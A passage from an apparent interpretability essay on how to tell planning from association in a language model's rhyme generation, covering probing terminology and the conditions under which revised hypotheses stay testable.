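A language model learns all of its weights in training, so a sceptic could call any step inside it an association. If "rabbit" at the line break caused the model to write "like", that link would be learned too. If "association" is defined this broadly, every result the table lists under planning would also fit the statistical reading, and no experiment on a language model could count against that reading.

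The planning reading has the same problem if any information about a later word counts as a plan. Planning would then include counting in twos, or storing some information about the rhyme at the line break and never using it. Ma and Rui avoid this by using separate terms. If a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at one position than elsewhere, they say only that the position has a "planning-compatible representation". They call it a planning site only after a successful swap.

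Either side can also protect its reading by revising it after an unwelcome result. If the line break does not matter, a proponent of planning can say that the plan is located at the rhyme word or spread over several positions. A sceptic can say that the lookup happens earlier in the line, although a lookup of "rabbit" early enough to influence "like" would already count as planning. These revisions may be correct, but they are testable only if they specify, before the next experiment, a position and which words will change.
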